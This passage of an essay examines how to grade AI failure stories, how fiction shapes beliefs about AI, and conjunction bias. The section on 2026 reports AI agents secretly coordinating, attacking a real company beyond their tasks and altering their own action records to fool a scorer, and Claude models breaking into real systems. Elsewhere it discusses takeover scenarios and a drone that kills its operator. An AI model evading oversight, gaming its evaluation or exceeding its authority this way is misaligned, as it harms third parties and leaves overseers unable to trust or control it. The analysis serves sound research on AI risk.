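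Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, tries to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their forecasts. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which could mean several things. But they also published a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave the forecasts on the main list a higher probability. If they gave each one 92.5%, their average log loss was 1.46 nats, compared with 2.08 for a sceptic who gave each one 1%. Giving every forecast 50% would have beaten both, with a loss of 0.69. Yudkowsky makes this point about sceptics, but it also applies to enthusiasts such as Kahn and Wiener.

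Accuracy varied widely by subject. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. The four worst-rated forecasts included the two about human hibernation and the one about using nuclear explosives for mining. Albright attributes the success with computers to steady trends of growing capability and falling cost that were already visible in 1967. Readers of AI failure stories would therefore do better to ask whether the abilities in a story continue a measured trend than whether the story seems strange.

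Predictions based on trends can also be wrong. Karnofsky cites two projects that graded predictions made in 1999 by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold forecasts of fast progress. His predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false. Among his predictions for 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

None of these lists consists of claims that people called absurd at the time, so Yudkowsky's claim remains untested in the form he gave it. The lists do show that 1% is far too low for the typical long-range prediction by a thoughtful writer on technology, but not that it is too low for the claims of someone who says he has invented a perpetual motion machine. A failure story by a researcher who has spent years on the subject presumably belongs nearer to the first group, though someone still has to check whether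 its author's record of predictions is closer to Asimov's or Heinlein's.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Christiano's stories from 2021 are old enough to check whether the steps in them have started to happen. It would be unfair to grade them like Kahn and Wiener's list, though, because he told them to show that certain alignment proposals could fail, not to forecast a date or a company.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000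 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Their motive seems to have been to understand the program that scored them. A mistake in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks. They soon found a way to give the required answers anyway, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. So they looked for ways to fool it, including altering the records of their own actions. The investigators found small alterations in about 7% of the records they evaluated. As far as they could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to evade.

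Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it.

The other case is milder. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner. An older model recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. A newer one considered whether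 its actions might be real, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is the company's assessment of its own product, and it was still discussing an outside review with METR when it published the account.

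### Which parts of the old stories matched

In Christiano's camera story, an AI fakes the evidence that people use to judge it because the fake looks better than any result it could actually achieve. The Hugging Face incident came close to this. An agent with an impossible task can't earn a good score honestly, so searching for a high score leads it to target the scorer. Christiano also imagined one system that corrupted the benchmarks its developers relied on and another that opened a security hole and enlisted an outside attacker. In the 2026 incident, the agents worked on the benchmark and carried out the attack themselves.

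Other steps in Christiano's story did not match what happened. His AI understands the world better than the people judging it, whereas OpenAI's agents were mistaken about how they were being judged. His AI also takes over every camera without anyone noticing. The real agents altered some records on a small scale, and nobody lost control of a company. Outsiders given six days and a lot of computing power reconstructed most of what the agents had done.

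The camera story and its sequels feature a single AI system, but the attack involved a crowd of agents that organised itself. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra lists five things she had got wrong before the investigation, including the number of agents, the amount of secret communication and the reason for the attack. She was also surprised that agents often risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Cotra had helped invent the game about the diamond in the vault five years earlier, but her errors suggest that expecting this general kind of failure did little to help her predict the details of this one.

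Anthropic's incidents fit the camera story badly, because the models were not trying to deceive the people who scored them. Most of the trouble came from a false belief about where they were, which a person in the same position might have shared for a while. The older model that carried on after recognising a real target is a better fit for stories about agents that exceed their authority. But it had been told to break into something, and in two of its four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

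Many of the stories have not been tested. Nobody has searched for a humanly understandable model of the world the way the atom story requires. The story in which AI systems gradually take over the economy and the instruments for monitoring them all fail together could only happen in a world that relies on AI far more than ours does. Neither incident involved a terrorist poisoning the training data, as in Shlegeris's story. The incidents also can't confirm Christiano's account of why an AI would behave this way, because they show what the agents did but not what in their training caused it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need access to the models and the training data, and ideally experiments that remove parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes.

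### From cheating to takeover

People disagree most about what the incident implies about the worst stories. Cotra feels that it is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover that starts inside an AI company. One of her readers suggested a simpler description, in which the system is trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator are useful ways to do that. Both descriptions fit the same messages. The simpler one is not very reassuring, because Christiano's camera story also requires only a system trying hard to score well.

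How much the incident should change someone's belief in the takeover story depends on how likely the incident was if no takeover ever comes, and hardly anyone wrote down an estimate of that before July. Suppose she gave the story a 10% chance beforehand and thinks an incident like this was 90% likely if the story is true. If she thinks it was 60% likely even if the story is false, because AI systems were already known to cheat on tests, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and her probability rises to 14%. If she thinks it was only 20% likely if the story is false, the ratio is 4.5 and her probability rises to 33%.

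### Remembering what one expected

Writing it down now is not as good, because of hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was and how firmly they had expected it. Someone who always feared AI will remember the incident as what she predicted, and a sceptic may remember always having said that agents would cheat on tests and that the argument was never about this. Similarly, when Tetlock's experts were wildly wrong, they called it a near miss and said they would have been right if one little thing had gone differently, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*. Cotra's list of surprises also relies on memory, since she published it after the investigation, but it is more believable than most such accounts because she remembers being wrong.

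Even someone who remembered every story would face the selection problem. Writers have produced many stories about AI going wrong. If there are 200, and each has a 1% chance of resembling the year's events by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Anthropic's account of a model that mistook real computers for part of an exercise might remind a film-goer of *WarGames*, the 1983 film about a military computer that can't tell a simulated war from a real one, but the resemblance doesn't make the screenwriters good forecasters. Anyone who looks for a match after the event will probably find one and not notice the stories that didn't match.

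The remedy is to choose the stories before checking any outcomes, then grade all of them. Christiano's stories only partly meet this standard. He published them long before the incidents, but they attract attention now partly because the incidents resemble them. Choosing whom to grade raises the same problem. When researchers asked for suggestions in *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, one reader said he could name Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, but only because he disagreed with Marcus and expected him to look bad.

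The grader also has to decide in advance what counts as a match. "An AI deceives its evaluators" covers almost anything, whereas "an AI alters its records and no one finds out for a year" is specific enough to turn out wrong. The grader should take the outcome from the most direct source available, because details change in the retelling. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says that thousands of agents collaborated on the secret message board, but the investigators had counted about 1,200. A story about a swarm of thousands would match the Axios account better than the investigators' count.

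Scenarios that give dates, as *AI 2027* does, are easier to grade. Cotra also set a date when she wrote, at the end of August 2026, that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Since she predicted that agents would be able to do this, not that they would do it, a grader would need to decide before February 2027 what evidence would show that they can't.

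## How fiction enters beliefs about the world

Hardly anyone who brings up *The Terminator* in a conversation about AI believes that it happened, but in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky says he thinks many people treat it as a historical case, as if the machines had attacked another planet rather like Earth. People who had seen the films didn't take them for a prophecy and hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day of the attack. But when he says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if asking about a real war on Alpha Centauri, and wonder whether history will repeat itself.

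Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to make people much more intelligent, because the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime* doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that this character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a fictional character's abilities as if they were real. He could properly have said only that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons that may or may not have included an honest forecast.

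### Availability and priming

Yudkowsky's explanation relies partly on availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people listened to lists of men's and women's names and judged which sex had more names. They wrongly chose whichever sex had the more famous names, because those were easier to remember. Films could distort judgement in the same way if people count the examples they remember without checking which ones happened. Someone who wonders whether AI will start a war can easily recall a film in which a machine starts one, but has probably never seen a film in which a machine runs a warehouse for forty years without incident.

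He also thinks that people form categories from fictional examples as readily as from real ones. Just as someone who has seen a few zebras expects the next one to be similar, someone who has seen a few Borg, the cold half-machine people of *Star Trek*, expects anyone with a computer in their brain to be cold. So when journalists hear about brain-computer interfaces, they ask whether the future will contain Borg rather than how anyone knows that such a device makes people less nice.

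Some of the evidence the essay relies on has held up poorly. Yudkowsky writes that a glimpse of a single word can strongly influence people's probability estimates, and asks how much havoc a two-hour film must cause. Psychologists call this influence priming. They have good evidence that people recognise a word like "nurse" slightly faster after seeing "doctor", but claims that a few words can have larger effects have often failed when other laboratories tested them. In a famous experiment published in 1996, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brussels in 2012, using infrared sensors to time 120 people, and found no such effect. In a second experiment, people slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to. Kahneman wrote in his 2011 book *Thinking,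 Fast and Slow* that readers had no choice but to accept the main conclusions of this research, but he later admitted that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants.

Given these failures, we can't argue that a film must be powerful because a single word is. Films may still have an influence, and better evidence on this comes from experiments in which people read or watched whole stories.

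### Learning false facts

*Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments in which people read short stories containing claims about the real world, some of them false. After a short delay, the readers took a general knowledge test. They were more likely to give an answer if they had read it in a story, whether it was right or wrong. Reading the stories repeatedly strengthened the effect in both cases.

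The readers knew they were using the stories to answer the questions, but reading a fact in a story still made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with wrong answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the story. It is good evidence that people can absorb a claim from fiction and then attribute it to their general knowledge. Yudkowsky describes a slightly different mistake, in which his acquaintances remember that the nuclear war was in *The Terminator* and cite it anyway.

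Warning readers that a story contains errors doesn't seem to help much. In the first experiment in *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006), students who had been warned relied on the stories as much as students who hadn't. In the second, the researchers warned everyone and gave some students stories written for 12-year-olds, expecting easier reading to leave more attention for spotting mistakes, but it made no difference. Readers learned fewer errors only in the third experiment, where they had to press a key each time they noticed one, and they still learned some. So telling an audience that "it's only a film" is probably less useful than asking whether each claim is true as it comes up.

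Stories are not necessarily better at spreading falsehoods than plain lists of sentences. Fazio, Dolan and Marsh (2015), in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, put the same kind of misleading references into both. In both of their experiments, people picked up more misinformation from the list, although they found the story more engaging. A reader following a plot concentrates on how events fit together and may hardly notice a stray fact. When participants had to fill in missing letters as they read, which forced them to attend to individual words, they learned more errors from the story but no more from the list.

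### What two weeks can do

Most people who discuss AI haven't watched *The Terminator* recently, so it matters whether a story's influence fades. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, found signs that it grows. They gave 58 people in Cologne a 19-page story about a kidnapping in which the characters make 16 claims about the world. Half of the claims were false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated their agreement with statements about these claims immediately, and the other half two weeks later.

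Appel and Richter found that people who had read a false claim agreed with the truth less than a comparison group did, by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately after reading and by 0.61 points two weeks later. They also compared the ratings for false claims with those for true ones. The truth of the claim accounted for 7% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the ratings at first and 28% after two weeks (a partial eta squared of .07 and .28). They call this increase over time a sleeper effect and explain that readers forget where a claim came from sooner than they forget the claim, so they lose their reason for discounting the claim while they still remember it. Marsh and colleagues had already found that after a week, readers are worse at identifying a story as the source of what they know.

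The experiment gives decent evidence that the influence of fiction lasts for two weeks, and weaker evidence that it increases. The shift was small in absolute terms, even after two weeks, and the researchers measured different people at the two times, 29 in each group. The effect of the false claims alone grew by 0.27 points, only about one and a half times its standard error, so the growth could easily be chance. Appel and Richter's statistically significant result came from comparing false claims with true ones, and the gap between them widened partly because people agreed more with the true ones. They also acknowledge that they didn't test whether readers had forgotten the source.

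### Getting lost in a story

Many psychologists think that stories persuade through transportation, meaning that readers become absorbed in the story and raise fewer objections. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed a questionnaire to measure transportation, with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it." They gave 97 students a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall, then asked them about the real world.

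The more absorbed half of the readers thought stabbings were more common, and were less willing to let psychiatric patients go out unsupervised. Both differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, though the second could more easily have been chance. In a later experiment with 274 students, the differences were about 0.3 and 0.16. In another, with 69 students, Green and Brock asked readers to go back and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 passages on average, compared with about 10 for the less absorbed readers.

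Everybody in these comparisons had read the story, so the differences don't show how much the story itself changed anyone's mind. The direction of causation is also unclear, because absorption may stop readers from noticing false notes, but noticing them also makes it hard to become absorbed. Green and Brock ruled out one alternative, that prior beliefs determined absorption, with a further study of 50 people, whose beliefs several weeks earlier did not predict how absorbed they became.

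A better test is to change how absorbed people are and see whether their beliefs change too, but this has proved difficult. Green and Brock told some students to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader, but several of them got caught up in the murder and forgot to look. In a final experiment, with 258 students, similar instructions did reduce absorption, and the readers' beliefs became less consistent with the story. Isberner, Richter and colleagues (2018), in *Empowering Stories*, note that other researchers have often failed to manipulate absorption, or have succeeded without changing anyone's beliefs. They had more success when they showed people a review praising or criticising a story before they read it. Readers who became more absorbed in a story about a strong heroine then felt more in control of their own lives.

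Researchers have also softened the original idea that a transported reader leaves the real world behind. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, describe transportation as varying from moment to moment, with attention most focused when suspense is high. In one study they discuss, people who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world. Readers may become critical when a story contradicts their own experience, but few people have any experience of a superintelligent machine that a film about one could contradict.

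### When readers know it is fiction

Green and Brock presented the murder story to some students as a newspaper report and to others as a short story from a literary magazine. The label did not reliably change how absorbed the students were or, in most comparisons, what they believed afterwards. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that people can draw on a story as if it were history without believing that it happened.

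But about a third of the students couldn't say afterwards which kind of text they had read. Among those who could, the fiction readers gave higher estimates of violence in the first experiment, but in the second, the readers of the supposed newspaper report agreed more with the story on two of the four topics. The first experiment had about 95 people, so the researchers would have missed a difference of half a standard deviation roughly a third of the time. The label could therefore matter more than the results suggest.

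The story was also true. Green and Brock had adapted it from *How We Die*, a nonfiction book by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland, so the "fiction" label was false. Readers who ignored the label were relying on a story about the kind of thing that does happen. Ignoring the label on a story about a robot from the future would be much more worrying.

### The X-Files experiment

Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, tested the effect of a story closer to one about a robot from the future. They showed 78 Belgians an episode of *The X-Files* in which a secret elite uses alien technology to take over the United States. About half answered questions about conspiracies before watching, and the rest afterwards. The researchers expected the episode to strengthen belief in conspiracies, but those who answered after watching agreed slightly less with the show's theories, by about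 half a point on a seven-point scale. This difference could have been chance.

Nera and colleagues suspected that the episode had backfired, so they repeated the experiment with 166 people in Britain, who read a summary of the plot and watched the last eight minutes. This time they found no difference in either direction. Across both experiments, the data were 20 times more probable if the episode had no effect than if it made people more conspiratorial. A reader who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 95% sure that the episode had no such effect. The data are weaker evidence against a very small effect, which would have produced similar results.

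Other films and programmes have changed people's views on controversial subjects. Nera and colleagues mention an older study in which Oliver Stone's *JFK* affected what viewers believed about the Kennedy assassination. They suspect realism explains the difference, since *JFK* has no aliens and Stone presented it as the product of journalistic research. In another study, an episode of *Law & Order* raised support for the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage didn't raise support for it, perhaps because Americans were already arguing about it so much. In the study *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read a story about a gay man at a college reunion, and the more realistic they found it, the more absorbed they were.

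If this explanation is right, a film about a time-travelling killer robot should persuade about as well as *The X-Files*, and a sober drama about an AI company might persuade as well as *JFK*. Nera and colleagues also suggest that people resisted the conspiracy theories because such theories are disreputable. The idea of an AI takeover may once have been disreputable enough to protect people from films about it. If so, that protection is weaker now that prominent researchers discuss the idea openly.

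In the experiment, people who already tended to believe in conspiracies also enjoyed the episode more, because they found it more plausible and coherent. Similarly, a survey might find that fans of films about dangerous AI are more afraid of AI, but the fear could have come first.

Kurt Braddock and James Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis of such experiments pooled 37 results on beliefs, from 7,376 people. The correlation between encountering a story and holding beliefs that agreed with it was 0.17. If you picked one person who had encountered the story and one who hadn't, the first person's belief would be closer to the story's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if stories had no effect. The results varied a good deal, and the effects of fictional and factual stories did not clearly differ. Many studies in this field test health messages written to persuade, so the average may not apply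 to a film made only to sell tickets.

### Facts, attitudes and plots

A story can leave readers believing a false fact, such as that exercise is bad for the heart, or change their attitudes, such as whether they want psychiatric patients to go out alone. Appel and Richter (2010), in *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion*, draw a similar distinction between information a story mentions in passing and its central theme. Earlier experiments had found that both can change beliefs.

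Someone who has watched a lot of films about AI may come away with an idea of how AI disasters unfold, even if he has learned few facts about computers and likes them as much as before. In *The Terminator*, for example, a machine becomes self-aware, decides that people are a threat and attacks them without warning, and a few brave survivors fight back. This plot pattern, or scenario shape, consists of who acts, from what motive, how fast, with what warning and how it ends.

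Such a pattern could mislead him in both directions. He might find a new failure story convincing because it follows the pattern, even if nobody has explained why the machine would attack. Or he might fail to recognise Christiano's story about the faked camera images as a story about dangerous AI, because nobody in it hates anyone and nothing appears to go wrong. He might even assume that the story involves a robot army and argue against that.

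Fazio and colleagues tested people on facts, so their experiments provide little evidence about how people learn plot patterns from stories. People learned fewer stray errors from stories than from lists because a story directs attention to how events fit together. A plot pattern consists of how events fit together, so stories may teach patterns better than they teach facts, though this is only an inference.

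The experiments that asked how often something happens are closer to the case of AI. Green and Brock found that readers who were more absorbed in a story thought stabbings were more common than less absorbed readers did. Appel and Richter describe a 1994 study of carjacking in which descriptions of individual cases distorted people's beliefs about the crime more after a week than at first. But stabbings and carjackings really occur, so people can correct a wrong estimate by looking up the frequency, which they can't do for wars waged by superintelligent machines.

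Researchers could test Yudkowsky's claim more directly by showing one group a film about a sudden robot uprising, a second group a film in which AI slowly takes over the economy, and a third group an unrelated film. Two weeks later, they would ask everyone to describe how AI might go wrong, and then to give probabilities to several sequences of events. If films work as he thinks, each of the first two groups should give the sequence it watched a higher probability than the other groups do. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in Braddock and Dillard's meta-analysis, they would need about 130 people in each group, more than four times as many as Appel and Richter had.

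### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI controlled a drone and earned points for destroying missile sites. He said a human operator sometimes told the drone not to attack, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers taught it that killing the operator was bad, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

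The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, included this in a summary on its website, and news outlets around the world reported that the simulation had taken place. The Air Force denied it. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. He said the Air Force had never run it and wouldn't need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

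Hamilton's drone story would do well in a round of the builder-breaker game, because it explains why a system trained this way might attack its own operator and why an obvious fix might fail. But like Christiano's stories, the thought experiment shows only that such a failure is possible. If a real system had found the trick by itself in a simulation, that would have been some evidence of how likely the failure is.

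For a short time, many people believed an invented case had really happened because news outlets reported it as fact. Those who missed the correction may still believe it. If readers forget the source of a story sooner than its content, even some who saw the correction may eventually remember only the story about the drone. The story probably also spread faster because its plot, a machine turning on its master, was familiar.

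The drone story was a thought experiment that people mistook for a test, so it is no evidence of whether AI systems attack whatever keeps them from a high score. A sceptic who laughed at the journalists and concluded from the correction that AI systems don't do this would be making the opposite mistake. By 2026, people who wanted to discuss the danger could cite the Hugging Face attack instead of the drone story.

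### Reagan's question

Fiction can also lead someone to ask a good question. In June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer by telephone and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar, Reagan described the plot a few days later at a White House meeting about missiles and arms talks. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen.

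Vessey said he would look into it. A week later he told Reagan that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. It gave the National Security Agency such a large role in protecting civilian systems that Congress later reduced that role. The inquiry was therefore more obviously useful than the policy.

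Reagan may well have been as open to influence from films as anyone in Green and Brock's experiments, but he asked whether the story was possible, and somebody checked. The government then acted because of Vessey's answer, not because of the film that had made Reagan worry about hackers. Someone who thinks of *The Terminator* when she hears about AI can also check whether her worry is realistic, provided that she asks a question that can be answered, such as whether anyone has connected an AI system to nuclear weapons.

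The film was also better informed than most. Its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had been warning since 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers, and he told them their idea was realistic. Reagan was therefore hearing, through the film, a warning that an expert had first given sixteen years earlier. Kaplan had good reason to include the episode because the answer to Reagan's question was alarming. If Vessey had said there was nothing to worry about, few people would remember that the president had asked.

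## What storytelling does to a failure scenario

The screenwriters of *WarGames* took an expert's advice, but they added a teenage hero, a countdown and a war that stops at the last moment. Ware's warning about networked computers contained none of these. Storytellers who get the technology right can still mislead people about how events would unfold, because they add what a plot needs even when it wouldn't belong in a forecast.

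### One path through the future

Yudkowsky argues in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that even the most careful science fiction is not an analysis of the future, because a story can't contain a probability distribution. In his example of a story that tries to, the hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%, and there is a significant chance that the hero is someone else. A forecaster can say "I don't know", but a novelist has to choose every detail, even the colour of a character's earrings. Readers then refer to all these details by a short name like "*The Matrix*", which makes them sound like a single idea.

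In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in capsules. Yudkowsky calls the claim that this will happen a 100-bit proposition. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds on a claim, and a 100-bit proposition starts at odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Five more bits raise them to 8 to 1, or 89%. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the claim worth considering, but someone who asks "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" behaves as if he already had the first 98 bits. Nobody has counted how many bits a film's scenario would need, and a vaguer claim, such as that AI will keep people alive for its own purposes, would need fewer.

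The film also influences which questions people ask. Those who start from *The Matrix* think of robot armies and wonder who would win. They are less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on how people build the first ones. Journalists have asked Yudkowsky whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.* He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, as if those were the only options.

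### What a good plot needs

In 1990 the physicist and science fiction writer John Cramer listed several conflicts between telling a good story and predicting accurately. The economist Robin Hanson later quoted the list and asked for a more detailed analysis. A story needs tension, so its technology can't be too powerful. It needs a future readers recognise, so the writer changes only a few things. It needs a small group of characters, though thousands of people play important parts in a real technological revolution. A writer also can't make a character much more intelligent than himself, so a superintelligent machine in a novel will tend to make plans a novelist could think of.

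The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, gives further reasons why the same few plots keep coming back, especially in films. Film and television need characters with bodies, and the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have a human actor play it. Conflict holds an audience's attention better than a perfect world does. Studios also like to finance films that resemble earlier successes. Lana Wachowski, who co-directed *The Matrix*, complained that "the system abhors originality". British news outlets, working to deadlines, often illustrate articles about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator. These explanations are informed opinions rather than measurements.

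The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how storytelling might distort people's estimates of danger in *Existential Risks* (2002). He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nobody takes its place. Such an ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes fight off robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. If films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overestimate dramatic dangers and find boring ones far-fetched. Bostrom calls this good-story bias and suggests correcting for it by moving some probability from interesting scenarios to boring ones.

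Bostrom only supposes that films shape our sense of which futures are plausible, and experiments on fiction and belief suggest that their influence is real but usually modest. Correcting for it needn't make the future look more dangerous overall, though Bostrom thinks it possibly should. Imagine someone gives a robot war an 8% chance and a quiet extinction 2%. If she halves the first and doubles the second, each has a 4% chance, and the total falls from 10% to 8%.

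Fiction as a whole is also more varied than the films people usually mention. Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
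| Machines that fulfil one's desires | People no longer needing each other |
| Power over others | Machines turning against us |

Only the last fear is the plot of *The Terminator*. E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) is about people who depend on a machine that runs everything and then breaks down, and it has no robot army either. So someone who says an AI failure story sounds like fiction may be right even when the story has no villain, though few people would have Forster in mind.

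### Failures without a villain

Christiano begins *What failure looks like* (2019) with the stereotype of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious AI takes its creators by surprise and quickly defeats humanity. He thinks failure probably won't look like that, and tells a two-part story instead. In the first part, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure, and they gradually lose control of everything else. In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence, and these eventually cause a breakdown. The essay and some later work offer an alternative to each feature of the stereotype.

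Film machines tend to have human motives, such as hatred or fear, but the first part of Christiano's story works even if no machine has such motives. In it, police forces use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. At first the AI helps to prevent crime. Later it hides the police's failures and suppresses complaints, because that also improves the figures.

A single villain is convenient for a writer, but some failure stories have no central character. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through a series of small steps, without any hostile AI or sudden breakthrough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a story of this type as a flowchart in which AI becomes capable, companies use it widely, people lose their jobs,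 and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. Many AI systems contribute, and no single event marks the disaster.

Audiences also need to see that the machine is dangerous. Christiano's influence-seeking systems, however, spend years making money for their owners and giving sensible advice, because being useful is the best way to gain influence. If developers reward systems that seem nice, influence-seeking systems have a reason to act that way.

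The failure can also happen without a long fight. In one version of Christiano's second part, military leaders find that an order they gave is ignored. They panic and try to respond, but they have to rely on the same automated institutions, and by then it may be too late.

Last-minute rescues are the hardest feature of stories to give up. Christiano imagines a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack that causes a few automated systems to fail, which makes others fail in turn and leaves people with powerful systems they can't get rid of. In the slower first part of his scenario, reformers appear and some countries slow down, but those countries fall behind economically and militarily.

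Removing the drama can mislead readers too. The news site Vox summarised Christiano's first scenario as one of human irrelevance, not necessarily extinction. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that its wording made people think no robot armies would ever seize control. Christiano agreed that readers had misunderstood where the story ended. He expected machines to take over by force perhaps about a year after people lost control. He had concentrated on the earlier period because people could still do something then. He also thought that anyone who pictures killer robots will underestimate the problem, because building an AI that avoids killing people seems fairly easy.

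Both men had a point. A reader who pictures an army may prepare for nothing else, but one who hears only about misleading statistics may not realise that the storyteller thinks everyone could die.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried that telling one vivid story may lead readers to think it describes the main danger or the only one. He listed five other possibilities, including AI propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane, and said that even the stereotyped takeover was still quite plausible. Christiano had written in the essay that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. He added in the comments that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His story describes what might happen if they don't.

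Stories of gradual failure also have conventions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises them for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. Real societies have strikes, recessions and elections, and a story that leaves them out simplifies events as much as one with a villain does. Fewer films have shown a slow decline, which may be a reason to give it more attention but isn't evidence that it will happen.

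### Why detail convinces

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second estimate should be lower, since every future with both events includes a suspension. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

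The conjunction fallacy is rating a detailed claim as more probable than a less detailed claim that it implies. Students made this error about disasters. They put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, but the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. Tversky and Kahneman think that people judge how well the cause explains the effect and let this influence their estimate of the chance that both happen.

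A motive can have a similar effect. Students read about Mr P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation, and ranked the possible findings by how likely they were. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive can only lower the probability, because it excludes killings for any other reason. A film that explains why its machine hates people may gain credibility in the same way.

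The forecasters in Istanbul didn't contradict themselves, because each saw only one version. In their defence, those asked only about the suspension may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of Poland. A scenario can teach people about a danger they had overlooked, but anyone it persuades should also make their estimate for the general outcome at least as high as their estimate for the scenario. For example, someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will take over by hacking a laboratory should put the chance of it taking over by any means at 5% or higher.

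In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises noticing the word "and". He says the forecasters should have divided their estimate by at least four for the extra detail. Dividing by four would have reduced 0.47% to about 0.12%, just below the other group's estimate for the suspension alone.

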